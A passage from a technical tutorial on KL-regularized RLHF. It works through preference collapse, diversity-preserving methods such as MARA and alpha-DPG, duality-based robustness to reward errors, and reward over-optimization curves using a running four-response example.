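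This experiment shows that MARA works, but it doesn't show that the ordinary target caused the loss of diversity. The ratio formula implies that the ordinary target keeps the original model's proportions of 1s and 2s. Runs that settled on the less likely answer moved away from that target, so something in the training process must have contributed.

The second task was creative question answering with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which score each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The second reward model in the table was not used in training.

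| | Reward from second model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 ± 0.009 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 ± 0.008 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 ± 0.009 |

With the usual reverse KL penalty, the gains over RLOO in reward and distinct answers are only slightly larger than their standard errors. The gains are clearer with a forward KL penalty, which has a different optimum. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had removed.

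In the third task, a chemical language model searched for molecules that bind well and are easy to make. MARA found on average 4% to 12% more distinct high-reward molecules than the standard method REINVENT, but broader measures of structural variety were about the same for both.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a possible cause of the single-answer runs. They study gradient ascent on expected reward, with one adjustable number per outcome. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate $p_i a_i-p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ is its reward minus the policy's average. If two outcomes have equal, above-average rewards, the more likely one therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other. They claim that KL regularization doesn't remove this pressure. But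 the penalized objective still has a single optimum, where equally good outcomes keep the ratio they have under the reference policy, so the result concerns the path of training and not the target.

One correction divides each reward by the outcome's estimated probability, so that a distribution proportional to reward is a stationary point of training. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, whereas the corrected version found all four.

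A developer can also change the reference distribution, the other factor in the target. *SAGE*, a method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reshapes this distribution without changing the reward, favoring underrepresented lines of reasoning where several seem plausible.

### Matching the labelers' proportions

MARA gives all good answers equal probability. On questions of taste or opinion, a developer may instead want each answer's probability to reflect how many people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that KL-regularized RLHF generally doesn't achieve this, even when the reward model is perfect.

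Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeler chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ are $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$. At β = 1, the target multiplies those odds by the odds under the reference model. Labelers choose B and C equally often, but when the target produces one of the two, it produces B 61% of the time. If labelers prefer one response to another four to one, but the reference model produces the other 99 times as often, the target produces the other about 25 times as often. The target's odds match the labelers' odds in general only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform.

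Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability and the trained model does so too, whatever the labelers prefer. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. One likely reason is length, since a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

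They then ask which penalty would reproduce the labelers' proportions. Suppose each response earns $r(y)+R(\pi(y))$ for some unknown function $R$. At the optimum, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. If the optimum is also to be $\pi(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$, then $r$ must equal $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

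The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, which leaves $-\log\pi$. Its average is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of spread. Matching the labelers' proportions therefore requires an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1 and no reference model.

Dropping the reference model can degrade the text, since almost all strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model was never trained to score them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They therefore used a conditional version, with the entropy bonus for responses that the reference model finds sufficiently likely and the KL penalty for the rest.

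The mismatch was measured as the KL divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences over sampled pairs. At β = 1, the conditional version reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A large mismatch remained, and the average length of Llama's responses grew from 108 to 254. At β = 0.1, the best reduction on Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

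Whether the influence of the reference model is a bias depends on what the reference model is for. In the Bayesian interpretation, it is a prior, and a posterior should depend on its prior. The reference model also protects against errors in the reward. With the proxy rewards of the four-response example, exact preference matching would produce D 89% of the time, compared with 23% for the KL-regularized target at β = 1. The conditional version does better than both, producing D only 8% of the time if its threshold lies between the reference probabilities of D and C.

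Matching preferences over strings also differs from matching preferences over opinions. If one opinion has ten phrasings and another has one, and labelers are evenly split between any two of the phrasings, preference matching makes the first opinion ten times as likely. Xiao and colleagues limit their aim to prompts without a single correct answer, which is sensible because some disagreement between labelers is error.

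### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, the target depends on the reference model's *pass rate* $\mu_0$, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The constant is then $Z=1-\mu_0+\mu_0 e^{1/\beta}$, and a correct answer has the target probability

$$p^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-\mu_0+\mu_0e^{1/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu_0+(1-\mu_0)e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

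As β goes to 0, the probability of each correct answer $y$ approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\mu_0$, and the probability of every wrong answer goes to 0. The limit is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. Suppose a checker accepts B and C and rejects A and D, so that $\mu_0=0.49$. The filtered model is then the policy "only B and C" from the first section, which answers B 61% of the time and C 39% of the time.

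The target's pass rate μ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\log\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

so the penalty strength fixes how far the log-odds of a correct answer rise. Dymetman recommends choosing the pass rate first and working out β from it. For a target of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A single β for a whole dataset therefore sets very different goals. At β = 0.1, a problem with a 10% pass rate has a target of 99.96%, but a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts has a target of only 2%.

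Setting β to exactly 0 gives a different result from taking the limit as β approaches 0. At β = 0, every policy that is always correct scores 1, so the filtered model ties with a policy that always answers B. At any positive β, the filtered model scores $1-0.71\beta$ and "always B" scores $1-1.20\beta$, so the filtered model scores higher, though at β = 0.01 the difference is only 0.005.

Small losses of accuracy easily outweigh such a margin. A policy that follows the filtered model 95% of the time and answers A otherwise is more varied than "always B", yet it scores lower when β is below about 0.07. If a network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, a weak penalty can therefore favor one memorized answer over a good but imperfect mixture.

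Training directly toward the filtered model by minimizing the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{filtered}})$, does not work. An ordinary language model gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none, so the divergence is infinite. This is true whether the model is wrong once in a billion attempts or nearly always, so the objective cannot rank the two cases. Even the RLHF targets have infinite divergence from the filtered model, although it is their limit.

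The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages only over correct answers, so it is finite if the policy gives each of them enough probability. For the RLHF target it equals $-\log\mu$, which goes to 0 as β goes to 0.

### Training toward the filtered model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, choose the filtered model as an explicit target and approach it with α-divergences. This family runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the policy and gives each a score of

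$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{filtered}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,$$

capped at 10. Wrong answers score −1, and a correct answer scores higher the more the policy neglects it. The method estimates the pass rate needed for $p_{\text{filtered}}$ from the answers it has already sampled.

Suppose the policy has drifted to 90% B, 5% C and 5% A. At α = 0.25, B scores −0.25 and C scores 3.6, so training pushes hard toward C. At α = 0.999, B and C both score almost 0 and A still scores −1, so training discourages errors but does little to encourage variety. Near α = 1, the method thus becomes ordinary policy-gradient training on the checker's verdicts.

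Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and held out 200 for testing. They measured pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 does.

GRPO without a KL penalty greatly improved pass@1, but the untrained model solved more problems when each was given 16 attempts. For one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. With α = 0.25, α-DPG had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1 considerably. With α of 0.995 or more, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on pass@1 and usually solved more problems in 256 attempts. No setting was best on both pass@1 and pass@256. These results come from one model and one kind of task. α-DPG is also unstable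 without the cap when α is about 0.5 or less.

Most of the reinforcement learning baselines in this experiment had β = 0, so they had no unique target. A fairer comparison is with GRPO at β = 0.1, whose target is nearly the same as the filtered model on any problem that the reference model solves at least 1% of the time. It retained more coverage than unpenalized GRPO, but α-DPG at α = 0.25 retained even more. Since the two methods have nearly the same target, this difference must come mostly from how they approach it.

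Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target, and add that the reverse KL's well-known tendency to favor a single mode applies when the policy cannot represent the target. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diverse. The filtered model keeps the reference model's 30 to 19 ratio of B to C, which preserves all the variety among correct answers, but GX-Chen and colleagues would prefer equal shares.

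The formulas support Kruszewski and colleagues on falling coverage when rewards are right-or-wrong. At every β, the target has a higher pass rate than the reference model on every problem that the reference model solves sometimes but not always, so its chance of success within $k$ attempts is also higher for every $k$. A trained model that solves fewer problems in 256 attempts than the original did has therefore not reached the target. With graded rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, because the target itself can put 88% of its probability on one overrated response.

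It is still unclear why the divergence matters so much in practice. It may change which policy is best among those the network can represent, or the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually, but they have not yet done so. If the final model is more varied than one trained at a high α throughout, the path matters.

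## Finding the reward errors that a penalty protects against

At β = 0.5, the target gives D 88% of the probability because the reward model overrates it. A stronger penalty reduces that share, which is why people often describe the KL penalty as protection against errors in the reward. Convex duality makes this claim precise by identifying the errors that a given penalty protects against, and D's error is not among them at any penalty strength.

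### Rewriting the penalty as a game

The double conjugate expresses a convex penalty as a maximum over vectors Δ that have one entry per response:

$$\Omega(q)=\max_{\Delta}\Big[\sum_y q(y)\,\Delta(y)-\Omega^*(\Delta)\Big].$$

The objective subtracts the penalty from the average reward, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$J(q)=\min_{\Delta}\Big[\sum_y q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\Delta(y)\big)+\Omega^*(\Delta)\Big].$$

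This describes a game in which the developer chooses a policy $q$ and an imagined adversary then subtracts $\Delta(y)$, which can be negative, from the reward of each response $y$. The game also adds $\Omega^*(\Delta)$ to the policy's score, which limits how much the adversary can gain by changing rewards. Actual training doesn't change the rewards. The game is another way to compute the penalized objective, and it gives the correct value for every policy, not only the best one.

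Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this game for the KL penalty and a single decision. The adversary's penalty is the reference average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which grows exponentially with the reward reduction $\Delta$. They proved that when the policy is optimal, the adversary's best reply leaves every response with the same net reward. They also used the game to explain why regularized policies randomize. A policy that always gives the same response loses heavily if the adversary lowers that response's reward. Without a penalty on the policy, the adversary cannot change any rewards, so there is no reason to randomize.

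The value of Ortega and Lee's game exceeds $J$ by $\beta(1-\log\beta)$, which is 1 at $\beta = 1$, because they dropped a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it matters for guarantees about how much reward a policy will get.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the game to decisions over many steps and to any objective that is concave in how often the policy takes each action in each situation (plus a continuity condition). It proves that the best value of such an objective equals the lowest value an adversary can reach by changing the reward, where that value is the best attainable reward after the change plus a penalty for the change. It also proves that the best regularized policy is optimal, without regularization, for the changed reward that the adversary picks.

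The second result is weaker than it sounds because, with one prompt and a KL penalty, the adversary gives every response the same changed reward. Every policy is therefore optimal under the changed rewards.

Brekelmans and colleagues replaced the adversary's penalty for changing the reward with a constraint, which gives an explicit set of allowed changes. They derived the worst reward change for any policy, including a partly trained one, and covered α-divergences as well as the KL divergence. They also used this approach to guarantee a policy's performance under reward changes in the set.

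### The robust set for the KL penalty

The guarantee follows from a fact derived earlier: no policy's objective can exceed the soft value. This holds for any reward vector, so we can apply it to Δ in place of $r$:

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\Delta(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Subtracting both sides from the average reward and rearranging gives

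$$\sum_y q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\Delta(y)\big)\ge J(q)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The left side is the policy's average changed reward. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big]\le 1,$$

the logarithm is zero or negative, and the average changed reward is at least $J(q)$. The changed rewards $r-\Delta$ that satisfy this constraint form the *robust set*. If the true reward is in the set, a developer who knows only the proxy reward and the KL divergence still has a guaranteed minimum for the true performance.

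The constraint contains the reference model and β but not the policy, so the allowed changes are the same throughout training. The worst of them does depend on the policy. It is

$$\Delta_q(y)=\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This *worst-case perturbation* lowers the reward of the responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of the others. Putting it into the constraint gives $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=1$, so it is just allowed. Its average under $q$ is β times the KL divergence, which means that the adversary takes away exactly as much as the penalty does. (Preference optimization uses the same log-ratio as a learned reward, as a later section explains.)

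For the target distribution, $\beta\log(p^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward minus the soft value. At β = 1, the four-response example gives:

| Response | Proxy reward | Worst-case perturbation | Changed reward | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 4 |

All four changed rewards equal the soft value. Game theorists call this *indifference*. At an equilibrium, a player who randomizes must get the same payoff from every option they use, or they would drop the worse ones. We used the same equality to find $p^*$.

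Away from the optimum, the changed rewards are not all equal, so the policy is not indifferent between actions. For the reference model, the worst-case perturbation is zero, which leaves the rewards at their original values of 0, 1, 1 and 4. Moving probability toward D would therefore raise the objective. With some other penalties, indifference can fail even at the optimum. Brekelmans and colleagues give a two-action example where the best policy never takes the second action, and the changed rewards are 1.05 for the first action and 0.95 for the second.

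### Two actions and a grid world

To show the shape of the robust set, Brekelmans and colleagues plotted it for two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy chooses each action half the time, the formulas above give:

| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better action | 51% | 57% | 95% |
| Worst-case cut to its reward | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

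In the plots, each axis shows one action's changed reward. Under a strong penalty, the boundary of the set is almost a straight line, so a cut to one reward is allowed if the other rises by about the same amount. Under a weak penalty, the boundary is close to a right angle. At β = 0.1, neither reward can be cut by more than 0.07, however much the other rises.

In general, a single response's reward can be cut by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. At β = 1, this limit is 0.69 for the common response A and 4.61 for the rare response D. The penalty can protect against much larger overestimates of rare responses than of common ones, but only if the reward model underrates other responses enough to compensate.

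In the grid world, an agent moves over time, getting 5 for reaching a pill and losing 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving right, toward the pill, and raises the rewards for moving up or down, toward the water. A strongly regularized agent is robust to large changes but has a lower regularized objective. With a weak penalty, the agent follows a nearly deterministic route, and the adversary can change the rewards only slightly. Brekelmans and colleagues also used indifference to check that their learned policies were optimal. They added the discounted value of the next square to each action's immediate reward, subtracted the perturbation, and found that all actions in a given square had the same value.

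These experiments test robustness only to changes in the reward. Robustness to changes in how the environment responds needs a different argument, one about objectives over many steps.

### Why constants matter

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had earlier reached the surprising conclusion that a larger entropy bonus can make a policy *less* robust. Brekelmans and colleagues traced this to the constant $\beta\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible actions. An entropy bonus of strength β equals a KL penalty toward the uniform policy plus this constant. Both objectives have the same best policy, but their guarantees differ because each guarantee refers to the value of its own objective.

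In the two-action example with β = 10, the entropy objective has a best value of 7.88, although neither action has a reward above 1.1. This value can be a valid lower bound only if the changed rewards are much higher than the original ones. Without the reference probabilities, the constraint becomes $\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1$, which forces every Δ to be negative, so the robust set excludes the original reward (Δ = 0). A larger entropy bonus raises the best value, so fewer changed rewards can satisfy the bound. With the KL penalty, Δ = 0 always meets the constraint, and the set grows as the penalty gets stronger.

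### Testing the guarantee on the four responses

Since Δ is the proxy reward minus the changed reward, the actual error in the four-response example is (0, 0, 0, 4). At β = 1 its constraint value is

$$0.99+0.01\,e^{4}\approx1.54.$$

This exceeds 1, so the true reward lies outside the robust set. The target's guaranteed average reward would have been 0.87, but its true average is 0.56.

A stronger penalty doesn't bring D's error into the set, because the constraint value, $0.99+0.01\,e^{4/\beta}$, is above 1 for every β. More generally, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so every error in the set must have a reference average of zero or less. If the reward model overrates some responses, it must underrate others by at least as much on average. This excludes any error that, like D's, overrates one response and underrates none.

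Comparison data cannot determine a reward's zero point, but whether an error lies in the robust set can depend on it. For example, if we add 0.43 to all four true rewards, the error becomes (−0.43, −0.43, −0.43, 3.57) and just satisfies the constraint. The target's true average is then 0.99, which is above the guaranteed 0.87.

The inequality from which we derived the guarantee avoids this problem. It holds for every error if we subtract the error's own soft value, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$, from the objective. Shifting the true rewards then moves both sides equally. For the target, this gives:

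| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised value | 0.647 | 0.866 | 1.762 |
| Constraint value of the actual error | 1.06 | 1.54 | 30.80 |
| Corrected lower bound | 0.523 | 0.437 | 0.048 |
| True reward of the target | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.107 |
| True reward after training on the true rewards | 0.613 | 0.723 | 0.877 |

The corrected bound is valid in every column, but a developer would have to know the error to compute it, and could then fix the reward instead.

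*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between training on a proxy and training on the ideal reward widens as the reward error grows and as the penalty weakens. The last two rows illustrate this, with a gap of 0.03 at β = 2, 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.5.

The change in true reward exactly equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the true reward and $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the factor by which the target multiplies each response's probability. In the example, the change is +0.07 at β = 1 and −0.38 at β = 0.5. A developer can estimate this change before training from the reference model's responses, provided that the sample contains D and someone can score the responses accurately.

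### What a stronger penalty buys

An error that satisfies the constraint at one penalty strength also satisfies it at every higher one. Strengthening the penalty therefore never removes an error from the robust set, but it lowers the guaranteed value. As β grows without limit, the set approaches all errors whose reference average is zero or less, and the guaranteed value falls toward 0.53, the reference model's average proxy reward. When β is very large, the best policy is nearly the reference model, and the guarantee is close to a tautology: if the proxy doesn't overrate the reference model on average, the reference model's average true reward is at least as high as its average proxy reward.

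The guarantee can hold even when training makes the model worse. Suppose A's true reward were 10 and the other proxy rewards were correct. The error would be (−10, 0, 0, 0), with a constraint value of 0.50, well inside the set. At β = 1, the target would get a reward of 3.58, far more than the guaranteed 0.87, but the reference model would get 5.53 because it gives A more often.

### Errors of learned reward models

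The derivation doesn't use information about how the reward model was trained or where it fails, so an accurate reward model and a poor one get the same set of allowed errors if they share a reference model and a β. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, restate the theorem for language models and point out that its guarantee assumes the reward model's error lies in this set.

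Some methods draw several responses and use a reward model to choose among them. The theorem applies when the choice is random, with probabilities given by the KL-regularized optimum. It does not directly apply when the method picks the single response with the best penalized score. In experiments, a simple penalty based on sentence length performed as well as or better than earlier regularized methods. One plausible reason is that it targets reward models' preference for long answers.

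Regularization can also help with errors outside the robust set. Husain and colleagues trained agents on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. They inflated the low rewards during training, by about 5 on the pendulum task and about 3 on the running task, and tested the agents on the true rewards. Some entropy regularization gave better results than none, but too much made performance worse. The guarantee cannot explain the improvement, because these errors only overrated behavior and so, like D's error, violate the constraint at every penalty strength.

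A developer who has a good idea of the likely errors can start from those instead. Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor choose a set of reward changes and derive the matching regularizer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the adversary an explicit distribution of possible rewards for each response, an approach described in the next section.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows all reward errors up to a chosen total size and minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the changed reward. In the four-response example, a total size of 4 is just enough to include D's actual error, but the policy with the smallest worst-case regret still always answers D. Its regret is at most 1, whereas always answering B could give a regret of 7, because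 D could be worth 8 under the allowed errors.

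## Measuring the attitude to risk: rare responses and uncertain rewards

The soft value, the best score the objective can reach, rises when the reference model's rewards become more spread out, as a risk-seeker's valuation would, even though the game against an adversary makes the KL penalty look cautious. We therefore separate the randomness in which response the model draws from the uncertainty about how good that response is.

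### The soft value as a certainty equivalent

Drawing one response from the reference model in the four-response example is a gamble. It pays a proxy reward of 0 with probability 50%, 1 with probability 49% and 4 with probability 1%. Suppose someone ranks gambles by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The sure reward $c$ that they rank equal to this gamble satisfies

$$e^{c/\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

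which is the soft value. The exponential curves upward, so high payoffs get extra weight and $c$ is never below the average. This is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. At β = 1 it is 0.87, although the gamble pays only 0.53 on average.

Expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ shows where the excess comes from:

$$c=\text{mean}+\frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}+\frac{\kappa_4}{24\beta^3}+\cdots$$

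Here $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ are the third and fourth cumulants, which describe the skewness of the rewards and the weight of their tails. In the example the variance is 0.369, $\kappa_3$ is 0.394 and $\kappa_4$ is 1.10. At β = 1 the first four partial sums of the series are 0.53, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83, and the full sum is 0.87. Response D has a probability of only 1% but accounts for a third of the variance and nearly all of the skewness. For this gamble the series converges only if β is above about 0.6. At β = 0.5 the first two terms give 0.90, about half the exact value of 1.76, so an approximation that uses only the mean and variance can badly understate the effect of rare responses when the penalty is weak.

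For any fixed policy, $J$ depends on the rewards only through their average, so two policies with the same average reward and the same KL divergence rank equally, however variable their rewards are. A preference for risk appears only after optimization, because training can move probability toward the reference model's high-reward responses. If every response earned 0.53, moving probability would not raise the average reward. Similarly, an option on a share is worth more when the share price is volatile, because the holder can exercise it when the price is favorable and let it expire otherwise.

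With accurate rewards, this is what a developer wants. Using the true rewards at β = 1, the soft value is 0.61 and the average is 0.49. But errors in the proxy also add to the spread, and that spread raises the objective just as much.

At β = 1, the soft value exceeds the average reward by 0.34. This premium doesn't change when we add a constant to all rewards for a prompt. So unlike soft values, premiums can be compared between prompts if the reward has the same scale on both.

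### The over-optimization curve

Over-optimization is a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in true quality. The targets of the four-response example trace out a full curve:

| β | KL from the reference model | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.799 | 0.585 |
| 1.42 | 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.598 |
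| 1 | 0.61 | 1.479 | 0.560 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 2.070 | 0.463 |
| 0.5 | 3.72 | 3.621 | 0.107 |

To see why the true reward turns down where it does, differentiate the target with respect to $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{d\,p^*(y)}{d(1/\beta)}=p^*(y)\Big(r(y)-\sum_{y'}p^*(y')\,r(y')\Big).$$

As β falls, a response gains probability only while its proxy reward exceeds the target's average. The good responses, B and C, each have a proxy reward of 1, so their combined probability, which equals the true reward here, peaks when the average reaches 1. Below β = 1.42, D raises the average above 1, and B and C start to lose probability. Below about β = 0.84, the target has a lower true reward than the untrained reference model.

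For arbitrary rewards, the same calculation shows that the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and true rewards under the current target. Over-optimization begins when that covariance becomes negative. A developer rarely knows the true rewards, but may know roughly how a reward model scores answers that are certainly good. An average training reward well above those scores is a warning sign of over-optimization.

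Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this kind of divergence in 2023, using a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. More recent data suggest one way it can arise. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and those of wrong answers one with mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ for a normal distribution is $e^{\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so moving from the reference model to the target changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

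$$\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls as β decreases. For example, if the mean score is 1 higher for correct answers, and the variance is 1 for correct answers and 2.25 for wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 60% at β = 1.25, then falls to 3% at β = 0.3.

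Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found this combination in real scores. They ran six reward models on a dataset of mathematics, formal proof and programming problems, with 10,000 responses per problem. Correct responses had the higher average score, but wrong ones often had the larger variance. When the top-scoring response is selected from a sample, accuracy can decline as the sample grows, because the larger variance of the wrong responses can outweigh the higher average of the correct ones.

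### Uncertainty about a response's quality

So far each response has had one known proxy reward. Now let the reward of response $y$ be uncertain, with distribution $p(r\mid y)$ and mean $\mu(y)$. For any fixed policy, $J$ is linear in the rewards, so averaging over the uncertainty replaces $r(y)$ with $\mu(y)$. Standard RLHF is therefore risk-neutral toward uncertain quality. For example, a response that is certain to earn 4 has the same effect on the objective as one that earns 5 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise.

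*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two alternatives, each a single "effective" reward to use in place of the mean. One follows from the Bayesian interpretation of RLHF, in which $e^{r/\beta}$ is a likelihood. If $r$ is uncertain, the likelihood of the response is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible values, and the reward that would produce this likelihood is

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}(y)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p(r\mid y)}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

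This is at least $\mu(y)$, so uncertainty about a response's reward makes the response more attractive. Substituting it into the soft value gives $\beta$ times the log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over both responses and their possible rewards. The optimistic formula treats the two sources of chance as a single gamble and is risk-seeking toward both.

The other alternative imagines an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$ and pays η times the KL divergence from $p$. (The adversary of the previous section changed a known reward for each response; this one changes the odds of its possible values.) The effective reward is

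$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}(y)=\min_Q\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big]=-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{p(r\mid y)}\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big].$$

Minimizing the bracket means maximizing $\mathbb{E}_Q[-r]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$, whose maximum is the soft value of the reward $-r$. The worst distribution is $p$ tilted toward low rewards. Mathematicians working on finance call the formula the *entropic risk measure*. It equals the certainty equivalent of someone with constant absolute risk aversion. Adding a sure amount to every payoff doesn't change how much such a person would give up to avoid the gamble.

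If the uncertainty is normal with variance $\sigma^2(y)$ and η = β, the optimistic and pessimistic rewards are $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ and $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With pessimistic rewards the soft value is then, to second order,

$$\text{mean}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]-\mathbb{E}_y[\sigma^2(y)]}{2\beta}.$$

The spread between responses raises the value and uncertainty about each response lowers it, at the same rate.

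### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of separately trained reward models is a simple source of such a distribution. Earlier work proposed combining the models' scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from the pessimistic formula. The mean is the limit as η goes to infinity, the minimum is the limit as η goes to 0, and the variance penalty is exact for normally distributed uncertainty.

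Suppose five reward models agree on A, B and C, but four of them score D at 5 and one scores it at 0. The mean for D is still 4. With η = β, the rules give:

| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective reward of D** | | | |
| Optimistic | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.89 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **True reward of the target** | | | |
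| Optimistic | 0.574 | 0.441 | 0.020 |
| Mean | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.107 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 0.597 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| Pessimistic | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.868 |
| Minimum | 0.613 | 0.723 | 0.877 |

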